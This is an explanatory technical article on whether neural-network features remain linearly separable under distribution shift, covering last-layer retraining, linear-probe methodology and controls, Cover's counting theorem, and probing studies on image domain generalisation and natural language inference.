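# Linear separability of shifted features despite classifier errors

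## How can features separate the classes when the classifier gets them wrong?

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train the network on a large set of labelled examples, and it usually works well on new examples of the same kind. It often works much worse when the new examples differ systematically from the training set, for example, if it was trained on photographs and is given drawings, or if it is given scans from a hospital that supplied none of the training scans. Machine-learning researchers call this difference distribution shift.

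The network's last step is a simple linear rule that turns a list of numbers, called features, into a class. In many cases, researchers have left everything before that step unchanged, fitted only a new linear rule using labelled examples of the new kind, and recovered much of the lost accuracy. The features still separated the classes, but the old rule put the boundary in the wrong place.

### The encoder, the head and the boundary

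Everything before the last layer is the *encoder*, written φ. It maps an input x to a feature vector φ(x), a list of numbers (2,048 of them in ResNet-50, a standard image network). The last layer is the *head*. It consists of a weight matrix W, with one row per class, and a list of biases b, with one entry per class. From these it computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction:

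f(x) = argmax(W·φ(x) + b)

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) divides a classifier this way. Names for the two parts vary; *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls them the "featurizer" and "classifier". The terms "last-layer features" and "penultimate-layer representation" both mean the vector φ(x), although they sound like different layers.

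The scores for two classes i and j are equal where (w_i − w_j)·φ(x) + (b_i − b_j) = 0. These points form a flat surface in feature space, called the *decision boundary*. The weights set its tilt, and the biases shift it. The head can only draw flat boundaries in feature space, even when the encoder transforms the inputs in very complicated ways.

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the encoder and head together to minimise the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i), where ℓ measures how bad a prediction is. This average includes no data from outside the training set. The training examples come from the *source* distribution, and the classifier has to work on the *target* distribution. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines a shift as any difference between the source and target joint distributions of inputs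 and labels.

Researchers use a *linear probe* to find out what a linear rule could get from a set of features. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the network and fit a separate linear classifier to the features at some layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A probe measures how much of the information in a layer a linear rule can use. That amount increases with depth, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one.

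*Last-layer retraining* works the same way, but its purpose is to replace the old head. The engineer freezes the encoder and fits a new head on chosen data.

### What changes between source and target

The evidence covers three main kinds of shift.

**A new domain or style.** The target comes from a place, a device or a medium that the training data did not include. PACS is a common test of this. As *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) describes it, the dataset has 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains: photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Experimenters train on three domains and test on the fourth. With plain ERM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 97.8% accuracy when photos were the unseen domain and 79.1% when sketches were. (Sketches may simply be harder, so not all of that difference is the price of the shift.)

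In a corruption shift, the target images show the same things as the source images, but with noise, blur, bad weather or compression added. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as the older AlexNet on clean images, but 77% as many on corrupted ones, averaged over the types, so the progress on clean images carried over only partly. These corruptions are generic, and adversarial perturbations, which an attacker tailors to one classifier to find the worst case, are a separate problem.

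In some shifts, the target contains the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the standard example, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The bird is the *core* feature because it defines the class, while the background is a *spurious* feature because it is only correlated with the class in the training data. ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, called *worst-group accuracy*, was 60.0%.

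*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, describes new domains and changed proportions with one formula. The data are a mixture of domains, and the shift changes the mixture weights. A target domain is new if its weight in training was zero. The proportions have changed if training included all the target's domains but in different shares. Both can happen together, as when satellite images come from later years and a different mix of regions. The formula also explains why people report worst-group accuracy. Error on any mixture is a weighted average of the errors on its groups, so changing the groups' proportions cannot raise it above the worst group's error.

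*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) also lists conditional shift, in which the same input has different label probabilities in training and at test time. Its example is a set of handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label differently in training than at test time.

### Splitting the target error

Write err_T(h) for the share of target inputs that a head h misclassifies when it sits on the frozen encoder. Let h_S be the source head, the one that came out of training, and let h* be the best linear head for the target on those same features. Then, trivially,

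err_T(h_S) = err_T(h*) + [err_T(h_S) − err_T(h*)]

The first term, err_T(h*), is the *remaining error*, which no linear head on these features can avoid. The term in brackets is the *recoverable error*, which a better head would remove. It can't be negative, because h_S is a linear head and h* is the best linear head.

This decomposition has a precedent in work without any shift. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang, 2023) uses a similar telescoping sum to split the error of a probe on an encoder trained without labels into four parts. The sum includes the error of the best possible probe on a given encoder, the counterpart of err_T(h*). For the modern encoders among the 169 studied, the largest source of error was fitting the probe to a limited number of examples. So a fitted head can have much higher error than h*, and an experiment with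 few target labels will tend to overstate the remaining error and understate the recoverable part.

Remaining error does not always come from the encoder, either. Thick fog can hide an animal so thoroughly that no encoder could recover it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) raises this problem for probes that predict numerical quantities. One probe's R² (the share of variance it accounts for) fell from 0.64 to 0.34 under a shift. That drop alone could mean either that the representation got worse or that the shifted data carried less information to begin with.

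### A worked example

Suppose the encoder produces a single number for each input. On source data, the numbers for class A follow a bell curve centered at −2, and those for class B follow one centered at +2, both with variance 1. The classes are equally common, so the best boundary is at 0. A point from class A lands on the wrong side only if it is more than two standard deviations above the class mean, which happens 2.3% of the time. By symmetry, the error rate for class B is the same.

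Now let the shift add 3 to every point, so that A sits around 1 and B around 5.

| | A misclassified | B misclassified | Overall error | Points called B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data, boundary at 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Shifted data, boundary at 0 | 84% | almost none | 42% | 92% |
| Shifted data, boundary at 3 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |

An error of 42% on a two-class task, where coin-tossing gives 50%, looks like a network that can barely tell the classes apart any more. Yet the distance between the classes is exactly what it was. Of the 42 points of error, about 2 are remaining error and 40 are recoverable, and the whole repair is a change of one bias from 0 to −3. (Someone who had only the source data could not have known to make that change, of course. The example comes with the answer built in.)

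A different shift could leave the midpoint at 0 but move the two means closer together, to −0.5 and +0.5. The old boundary would still be the best one available, and it would misclassify 31% of the points. This error is lower than 42%, but the situation is much worse because a new head could not reduce it. Target accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a new head would help.

"Separable" can have a strict or a graded sense. Two classes are strictly linearly separable if some flat surface has every point of one class on one side and every point of the other class on the other. Classes A and B in the example follow overlapping bell curves, so they were not strictly separable even before the shift. The graded sense suits this evidence better. It defines linear separability as the accuracy that the best linear head reaches on *new* samples from the same distribution, which in the example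 is 97.7% both before and after the shift of 3. Alain and Bengio already used the graded sense when they wrote of the "level of linear separability" at a layer.

### Bad features or a bad head?

A classifier can fail under shift because the encoder produces features that no longer distinguish the target classes, or because the source head misclassifies features that still do. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) described both explanations in *Domain-Adjusted Regression* and noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had directly tested which was right. Researchers usually trained the whole network and reported its test accuracy, which reveals little about the features or the head separately. Rosenfeld and colleagues favoured the second explanation because, in their experiment, a new head with access to target labels did nearly as well as a whole network with the same access.

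The choice matters because the remedies differ a lot in the effort they require. If the features are bad, the encoder has to be trained differently, which many methods attempt. Among those that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared, CORAL pushes the features of the training domains towards the same mean and covariance, DANN trains an adversarial network to make their distributions match, and IRM tries to learn features on which one linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. When they reran such methods under equal conditions, training 45,900 networks, carefully tuned ERM was competitive with all of them. This counts against the idea that ERM's features are the bottleneck but doesn't refute it, since the alternatives may just have been poor at improving features.

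If only the head is wrong, a logistic regression trained on the frozen features can replace it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* for cases like Waterbirds, where they argued that the encoder learns the core features but the head gives the spurious ones too much weight. The fit takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large ImageNet models, but it needs suitable labelled data.

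More recent work on adapting networks during use often starts from the same diagnosis. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, attribute the loss of accuracy to features that no longer line up with the head's weights for their class. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) describes shift as a displacement of features relative to the geometry that a fixed head assumes, and its method corrects the features before they reach the unchanged head. Correcting the features can be equivalent to changing the head. In the worked example, subtracting 3 from every point gives the same predictions as moving the boundary to 3. If a single linear correction turns φ(x) into M·φ(x) + c, the old head computes W·M·φ(x) + (W·c + b), which is just another linear head on the original features. Whether the features themselves are bad depends on whether the encoder has to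 learn something new.

There are other possibilities besides these two explanations. Uselis and Oh doubt that the last layer is the right place to look, because earlier layers of the same network often support better classification of the target. A head can also fail badly on features that separate the target classes almost perfectly but are bad in another sense. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) analyse a small model with two binary cues, one that always agrees with the label and a background cue that disagrees with it at a rate δ, which varies between environments. An encoder that records only the background cue can still score close to the optimum on the training objective they study. The best source head on top of that encoder has an error in each environment of exactly that environment's δ.

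If δ is 5% in the source and 95% in the target, the head's error rises from 5% to 95%, and a new head that swaps the two labels brings it back to 5%. Under this split, 90 points of the target error are therefore recoverable, even though the encoder discarded the reliable cue. A new head helps only if the background cue is still informative in the target. In an environment where δ is 50%, the same features carry no information about the class, and every head is wrong half the time.

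## How is separability measured, and when does a probe mislead?

Researchers estimate the error of h*, the best linear head for the target, by fitting a head to a limited sample of labelled target inputs and testing it on others. Computing the error exactly would require a label for every input the target distribution could produce.

### The protocol

1. Freeze the encoder. Its weights must not change, and neither must the running averages that some networks keep for batch normalisation, since updating those on target inputs is already a form of adaptation.
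2. Pass every labelled target input through the encoder once and store the feature vectors.
3. Split the vectors into training, validation and test parts. Scans of one patient, or frames of one video, all go into the same part.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training part, and use the validation part to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.
5. Report the accuracy on the test part.

Logistic regression turns the head's scores into probabilities, p(k | x) = exp(w_k·φ(x) + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j·φ(x) + b_j), and minimises

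−(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i) + γ‖W‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy, which Delbari and Pilehvar (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, minimise on the features of language models. If a flat surface separates the training points perfectly, this term has no minimum, because multiplying that surface's weights and biases by ten always lowers it. The penalty γ‖W‖² keeps the weights from growing without limit and determines which of the many separating boundaries the fit produces. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, make the fit more stable still by averaging the weights of ten logistic regressions, each trained on a different random subset of the retraining data.

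The test split needs to be fairly large. At 90% accuracy on 500 test points, the standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so a two-point gap between two encoders could easily be due to chance.

### Which data the probe learns from

A probe's training data determine what a high score means. In the worked example, the source classes sit at −2 and +2 and the target classes at 1 and 5. Three probes on that same single feature give very different results:

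| Probe trained on | A high score shows that | Boundary | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | some head works on the target | 3 | 42% | 2.3% |
| Source and target equally | a single head works on both | 1.5 | 15% | 15% |
| Source only | a boundary learned on the source carries over | 0 | 2.3% | 42% |

Only the target-only probe directly estimates the remaining error. A source-only probe can fail completely even when the classes are perfectly separable, as it nearly does here.

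Rosenfeld and colleagues used a joint probe. They fitted one head to samples from all domains, including the target, and scored it on other target samples. Because this head has to serve every domain, its target accuracy tends to understate what a head fitted only to the target could reach, although the extra source data may help when there are very few target labels.

A joint head can also score well by using the domain as a feature, so a good joint score doesn't show that the classes stayed where they were. Suppose the encoder in the worked example had a second feature d, equal to 0 on source inputs and 1 on target inputs. The single linear rule "class B if x − 3d > 0" then puts the boundary at 0 for the source and at 3 for the target, and the error is 2.3% on both.

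The joint probe has a counterpart in the theory of domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the target error of any two-class classifier from a given family. Take the family to be all linear heads on the frozen features, and let h_J be the head with the lowest sum of source and target error. They call h_J the ideal joint hypothesis. Its combined error, the *ideal joint error*, is

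λ = err_S(h_J) + err_T(h_J)

Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound for any head h is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d_HΔH + λ

where d_HΔH is twice the largest difference between source and target in how often two heads from the family disagree. The proof is short. On the target, h can be wrong only where h_J is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½d_HΔH more often than on the source, and on the source they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

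In the one-feature example, λ is 31%, ½d_HΔH is about 44% and the source head's source error is 2.3%. The bound on that head's target error is therefore about 77%, well above the actual 42%. If λ is large, no head does well on both domains, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that we cannot hope to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone. If λ is small, the remaining error must be small too, because err_T(h*) ≤ err_T(h_J) ≤ λ. But the remaining error can also be small when λ is large, as in this example, where it is 2.3%.

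Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, but estimating λ requires target labels, so adaptation methods usually just assume λ is small, as *Cross-domain error minimization for unsupervised domain adaptation* (2021) points out. When target labels are available for analysis, λ can be estimated. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) trains a linear classifier on labelled features from both domains, and the classifier's average error corresponds to λ/2. By that measure, λ was significantly higher for DANN, which aligns the domains adversarially, than for the paper's proposed method. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, had already found that adversarial alignment unexpectedly made features worse at telling classes apart. A method can therefore reduce the divergence term of the bound while increasing λ.

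The three probes correspond to different values of α in a family of heads that Ben-David and colleagues also study, which minimise α·err_T + (1 − α)·err_S. Setting α = 1 gives the target-only probe, α = 0 the source-only probe and α = ½ the equally weighted one. Pooling 9,500 source images with 500 target images sets α to 0.05, perhaps unintentionally, so the resulting head will mostly fit the source.

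### Why high dimension flatters a probe

With enough features, a linear head can separate almost anything. A counting theorem named after Thomas Cover makes this exact. Take p points in N dimensions with no coincidental alignments among them ("general position"). There are 2^p ways to divide them into two classes. The number of these that a flat surface through the origin can separate is

C(p, N) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{N−1} (p−1 choose i)

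Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a compact proof that counts C(p, N), the number of separable divisions of p points in N dimensions, by adding one point at a time. Each separable division of the p points stays separable with the new point on at least one side. If some separating surface passes exactly through the new point, shifting the surface slightly can put the point on either side, so that division counts twice. Requiring the surface to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so there are C(p, N−1) such divisions. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step gives the sum.

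The decision boundary of a head with a bias doesn't have to pass through the origin, but appending a constant 1 to every feature vector turns the bias into one more weight. Four points in a plane then have N = 3, and the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the remaining pair.

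Many language encoders output 768 features, so N = 769. For up to 769 points the formula gives C = 2^p, so a linear head can fit every labelling, including random ones. At 1,538 points it can fit exactly half of them. The separable share falls sharply around that point, from about 93% at 1,480 points to about 6% at 1,600. For the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, the corresponding thresholds are 2,049 and 4,098 points.

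Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits the counting result to several earlier authors and uses it to derive a capacity of two random points per weight. He also called a new point ambiguous if boundaries that fit the training set can put it in different classes. With random labels in high dimension, almost every new point is ambiguous until the training set exceeds about two points per weight. Cover stated that this analysis ignores the clustering of points within real classes and the tendency of training algorithms to place the boundary midway between classes. Both can make a small sample much more informative than the random case suggests. So a probe trained on 700 labels may well have found a real boundary, but its perfect score on those 700 points is not evidence that it did.

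### What the controls rule out

Scoring on new points avoids this particular misleading result, because a head that fits 700 random labels perfectly is right about half the time on new points with random labels.

Refitting the probe on shuffled labels checks whether the measurement is sound. Held-out accuracy should fall to chance, or to the share of the largest class if the classes are unequal. Higher accuracy suggests a fault, such as scoring the probe on the points it was fitted to. Delbari and Pilehvar did find above-chance accuracy with shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models, mean accuracy on a two-answer task stayed near chance with shuffled labels, between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes fitted to the real labels reached at least 99.97%.

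Shuffling the labels does not reveal memorisation when the test part contains near-copies of training points. A probe can score well on the real labels by memorising the originals, but shuffling gives each copy its own random label, so memorising no longer helps. The *control tasks* that Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* detect this memorisation. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control, they gave each distinct word one random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. Grammar could not predict these tags, but a probe that recognises a word can memorise its tag and reuse it on new sentences.

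A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. The probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but selectivity was 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the other. Selectivity also changed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer was slightly more accurate than the second on the real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

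The control task works only if each word gets one fixed random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, leaves this out when it describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. Without a fixed label per word, the labels would just be shuffled, and held-out accuracy would drop to chance for both probes.

In other data, the recurring feature may be something other than a word, such as a position in a chain of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's internal states along such a chain to predict which states an intervention will succeed for. Success is more common early in the chain, so a probe could score well just by recovering a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffles the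 real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 and 0.263 in the two models tested, where guessing scores 0.5. The second control would suit shifted data well. If diagnoses were shuffled among scans from the same hospital, any remaining accuracy above chance would come from recognising the hospital.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes the use of control tasks to judge probes. It tested a probe that works by prompting the language model, and the probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite ranking. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. If word identity is already easy to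 read from the representation, part of the control score comes from the representation. Low selectivity is therefore a warning sign, but its size is hard to compare across very different probes.

These controls don't establish what the encoder contributed, because the probe is trained on labels that define the task. Hewitt and Liang note that when a representation keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. The probe can then succeed even if the encoder learned nothing about the classes, as long as the encoder preserved the differences between them. A linear probe is much less expressive than a deep network, but with hundreds of features and thousands of labels it can still learn a good deal by itself.

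Running the same probe, with the same labels and split, on other representations tests whether a high score reflects what the encoder learned in source training. Raw pixels or word counts show whether the task was easy from the start. An untrained encoder, with the same architecture and random weights, shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and from having many features. The encoder before fine-tuning shows how much was already there from pretraining; Rosenfeld and colleagues ran this check and found that pretrained features alone did not ensure good performance. If any of these baselines matches the trained encoder, the probe's score is not evidence that the network learned the class from source training.

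Someone who wants to repair a classifier needs only a head that works on new target inputs, even if the encoder is untrained. Baselines such as a probe on an untrained encoder become essential when the claim is that the network has learned to distinguish the classes but its original head fails to use that information. Even with those baselines, predicting something from the features doesn't prove that the original head relied on it. Izmailov and colleagues sometimes fit a second linear classifier to the same features to predict the spurious attribute, and one encoder can support predictions of both the class and that attribute.

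Plotting accuracy against the number of target labels shows more than a single score. If accuracy is still climbing at the largest sample, the score understates separability. If a trained encoder reaches 90% with 50 labels and an untrained one needs 5,000, training has made the classes much easier to learn from the features, even if the two curves eventually meet. Hewitt and Liang found that cutting the training sentences from 39,832 to as few as 400 could make part-of-speech probes more selective, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. On a second task, predicting grammatical links between words, the same cut significantly lowered real accuracy, so a small sample is not a safe default. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses a similar idea to produce one number, the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already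 has the features. More bits are needed when the probe requires a lot of data or a complicated rule.

Finally, a nonlinear probe tests whether the features contain class information that no linear probe can recover. If the nonlinear probe did much better than a linear one, replacing the head with another linear head couldn't recover all the class information in the features. *Refit the Probe* found that the two kinds of probe differed by no more than about six points, in either direction.

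### Two-dimensional pictures

Papers often show features as a coloured scatter plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. These algorithms place points on a plane so that near neighbours in feature space stay close together. The plot therefore mostly reflects which points are neighbours, rather than whether the classes are linearly separable.

Classes can overlap completely in such a plot and still be separable. Suppose one of 768 features is −1 for class A and +1 for class B, and the other 767 are noise with variance 1. A head that uses only the first feature classifies every point correctly. But the squared distance between two points of the same class averages 1,534, with a standard deviation of 78, and the average for two points of different classes is only 4 higher. A point's nearest neighbours are therefore almost as likely to come from the other class as from its own, and the plot will show the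 two colours mixed together.

A plot can also make classes look linearly separable when they are not. If four tight clusters sit at the corners of a square and opposite corners share a class, each cluster appears separate and has a single colour, but the best straight boundary classifies only three of the four correctly. A plot can mislead in the same way when one class surrounds another like a shell.

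Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the features linearly onto the directions of greatest variance, so if a straight line separates the plotted points, a flat surface separates the same points in the full feature space. Overlap in the plot doesn't prove that the classes are inseparable. Delbari and Pilehvar's three-dimensional PCA plots keep about 77% of the variance of 768 features, and the classes could be separable using the discarded directions, which hold the other 23%. Separation in a plot applies only to the plotted points. If someone uses the labels to choose the projection, they can find one that perfectly separates any 769 points in general position, whatever their labels, by Cover's theorem.

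## What do linear probes on target data show?

Two studies, one on images and one on sentence pairs, directly tested whether classifiers fail on target data because of a bad head despite good features. Both found that a new linear head could separate target classes that the old head confused. Some of the largest gains in the sentence-pair study are also the hardest to interpret.

### Photographs, drawings and sketches

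Rosenfeld and colleagues worked with DomainBed, the collection of image datasets and training code that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for their comparison of methods. Each dataset shows the same classes in several domains, which take turns as the target. The experiment compared three procedures, all starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet:

1. Fine-tune the whole network by ERM on the source domains only.
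2. Fine-tune the whole network on all domains, including labelled images from the target.
3. Take the encoder from the first procedure, freeze it, and fit a new linear head to labelled features from all domains, including the target.

Rosenfeld and colleagues call the last two procedures "cheating", because the benchmark normally allows no target data in training. But they split every domain 80/20 at random and did not train on the test images. They also chose the encoder's training settings by accuracy on held-out source images, so target labels did not influence the features in the third procedure.

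The new head beat the best results of the time by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to the network trained on everything and sometimes did better, although on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. Rosenfeld and colleagues plotted these accuracies instead of tabulating them. They did tabulate how well heads fitted only to source features do on each unseen domain, and how similar the best heads for different domains are:

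| Dataset | Easiest unseen domain, source-only head | Hardest unseen domain, source-only head | Similarity of the domains' own best heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.7% (photos) | 74.9% (sketches) | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Office-Home | 75.8% (real photos) | 52.1% (clip art) | 0.59 to 0.69 |
| VLCS | 97.6% (Caltech) | 66.1% (LabelMe) | 0.20 to 0.44 |
| DomainNet | 59.0% (real photos) | 12.6% (quick drawings) | not given |

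Since a well-tuned ERM network was the state of the art on this benchmark, the 10 to 15 points are roughly the error that a head shared by all domains can recover. The comparison with the second procedure shows how much the encoder has lost. If the new head does as well as a network that learned its features with target labels, the encoder has lost nothing that this architecture could have gained from the same data, but it has lost some useful information on the few domains with a 5-point gap.

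The remaining error can still be large, since adding fifteen points to 52% accuracy would leave a third of the clip art misclassified. But the fully retrained network also makes many errors, which Rosenfeld and colleagues treat as a separate problem of learning several domains at once. So the experiment supports a relative claim, that a new head recovers most of the accuracy lost to the *shift* on these datasets.

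Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the same kind of head did much worse on the pretrained features, which suggests that the labels and 2,048 features alone don't explain the new head's accuracy on the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on photos, paintings and cartoons had apparently made sketches easier to classify, even though the training set contained no sketches. When they narrowed the last layer in a further test, accuracy mostly fell for every method, but the overall pattern held. The new head's advantage over ordinary ERM shrank when they cut the number of features heavily. Some of that advantage therefore depends on a wide last layer, which may preserve differences that the source head doesn't use.

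The similarity column shows one reason why a source head fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted a separate head for each domain and measured the cosine between the weight vectors for the same class, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In VLCS, whose four domains are all photograph collections, the heads have very little similarity. Rescaling each domain's features to a common covariance raises the similarity to between 0.59 and 0.72, and the paper's training method, DARE, is based on this idea. The low values call for some caution because many domains had fewer images than features. Many boundaries would therefore have fitted the same points equally well, and two heads can point in different directions yet classify most real images the same way.

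Rosenfeld and colleagues also conclude that a small amount of target data would be enough to retrain the head. Their main experiment doesn't test this, because they trained the head on 80% of the target domain.

### Hospitals and coloured digits

A few months earlier, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, had asked nearly the same question and got different answers on different datasets. Their split of the target error is finer. With h_J again standing for the best head that source and target can share, it amounts to

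err_T(h_S) = err_T(h*) + [err_T(h_J) − err_T(h*)] + [err_T(h_S) − err_T(h_J)]

The first term is the remaining error. The first bracket is the error added by using one head for every domain, and the second is the error added because training found the wrong shared head. Rosenfeld and colleagues' joint head measures only the second bracket.

Galstyan and colleagues first used handwritten digits. In each domain, every digit had its own randomly drawn colour, so colour identified the digit perfectly within that domain but was useless in the next. Most training methods had error rates above 80% on an unseen domain, yet the features of each domain stayed almost perfectly separable. Because colour also identifies the digits within the new domain, a target probe can succeed by reading colour even if the encoder has learned nothing about shape. The separability therefore doesn't show that the encoder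 learned good features and only the classifier head failed.

The second dataset, Camelyon17, gives a less favourable result. It holds 450,000 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the classifier must detect tumours. No head removed all of the error on the hospital used for validation. For the methods that performed well, the error that no head could remove was the largest part of the total, and its size varied a lot between random seeds and during training. On the test hospital, the head caused most of the error in the first epochs. As training went on, the encoder made the hospitals' features more alike, and the test hospital's classes became harder to separate.

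Galstyan and colleagues then froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only a head on the source hospitals. Error on the test hospital was 7.0%, against 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the gap can't be attributed to freezing alone. A linear head fitted with data from the unseen hospitals got 6.2% error there, an improvement of only 0.8 percentage points.

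On the validation hospital, the supposedly best head, fitted using that hospital's labels, had an error of 12.3%, while a head trained without those labels had an error of 9.7%. The first head was therefore not h*. Galstyan and colleagues warn that their logistic regression may not find the optimum.

### Pairs of sentences

Delbari and Pilehvar studied natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They fine-tuned DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, three language encoders from 2018 and 2019, on 392,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, with five random seeds each. Then they froze the encoders and fitted linear probes to the labelled examples of several test sets designed to expose shortcuts.

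One of them is HANS, in which all the words of each hypothesis also occur in its premise, but only half of the premises entail their hypotheses. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors", but a classifier that counts shared words will predict that it does. All the stress tests except the numerical one add an empty phrase such as "and false is not true" to MNLI validation pairs. The numerical test uses sentences from arithmetic word problems. SICK is an older set of short scene descriptions.

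For BERT, the results were:

| Test set | Original head | Linear probe | Probe, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation | 84.4% | 82.4% | 48.0% |
| Stress test, padded premise | 82.3% | 80.3% | 47.7% |
| Stress test, "and true is true" | 59.0% | 80.9% | 48.0% |
| Stress test, "and false is not true" | 56.0% | 80.1% | 47.9% |
| SICK | 56.4% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| HANS | 65.0% | 95.6% | 56.2% |
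| Stress test, numerical | 42.6% | 97.4% | 51.5% |

The 65.0% on HANS is the average of 97.7% and 32.4%, the accuracies of BERT's head on pairs with and without entailment. DistilBERT's head was right on only 9.6% of the pairs without entailment, yet its probe reached 91.1% on the whole set. In Delbari and Pilehvar's plots, most HANS points lie inside the region that the head assigns to entailment, and the two true classes are separated within that region. If so, moving the boundary should recover much of the lost accuracy, and earlier work did find that changing the decision threshold alone considerably affects BERT's accuracy on HANS.

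Two BERT models that differed only in their random seed scored 67.6% and 52.8% on HANS, while their probes scored 95.5% and 95.0%. Delbari and Pilehvar conclude that the encoder learns the same thing every time and that the randomly initialised head causes the instability. The similar probe scores show that the classes were about equally separable in both runs, but the encoders could still have differed, because fine-tuning changes the encoder too. If one encoder moved every HANS point a little further into the entailment region, the head's accuracy would fall and the probe's would stay the same.

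In a second experiment, Delbari and Pilehvar tested whether the shortcut comes from the training data, in which pairs with many shared words are more often entailments. They discarded pairs until all three labels were equally common at every level of overlap, which left 235,000, and trained BERT again. Accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 32.4% to 48.8%, but accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 97.7% to 79.1%, so overall accuracy hardly changed. They take this as evidence against word overlap as the main cause. It could also mean that balancing the labels weakened the shortcut, but that the head then made more errors on entailed pairs and fewer on the rest, much as it would if its threshold were shifted.

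BERT's head is a small network with a hidden layer, and the probe uses the vector that enters this network. The probe therefore tests a representation slightly earlier than the last-layer features, which could explain part of its advantage.

### Were the probes scored on their own training points?

The last column of the table looks wrong. With three equally common classes, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should be right on about 33% of *new* examples, but here it is right on 48%. HANS has two classes of exactly equal size, so unequal classes can't explain its 56% either. Delbari and Pilehvar remark that a probe's accuracy on random data can exceed chance in high dimension when the dataset is small, but this is true only on the points the probe was fitted to.

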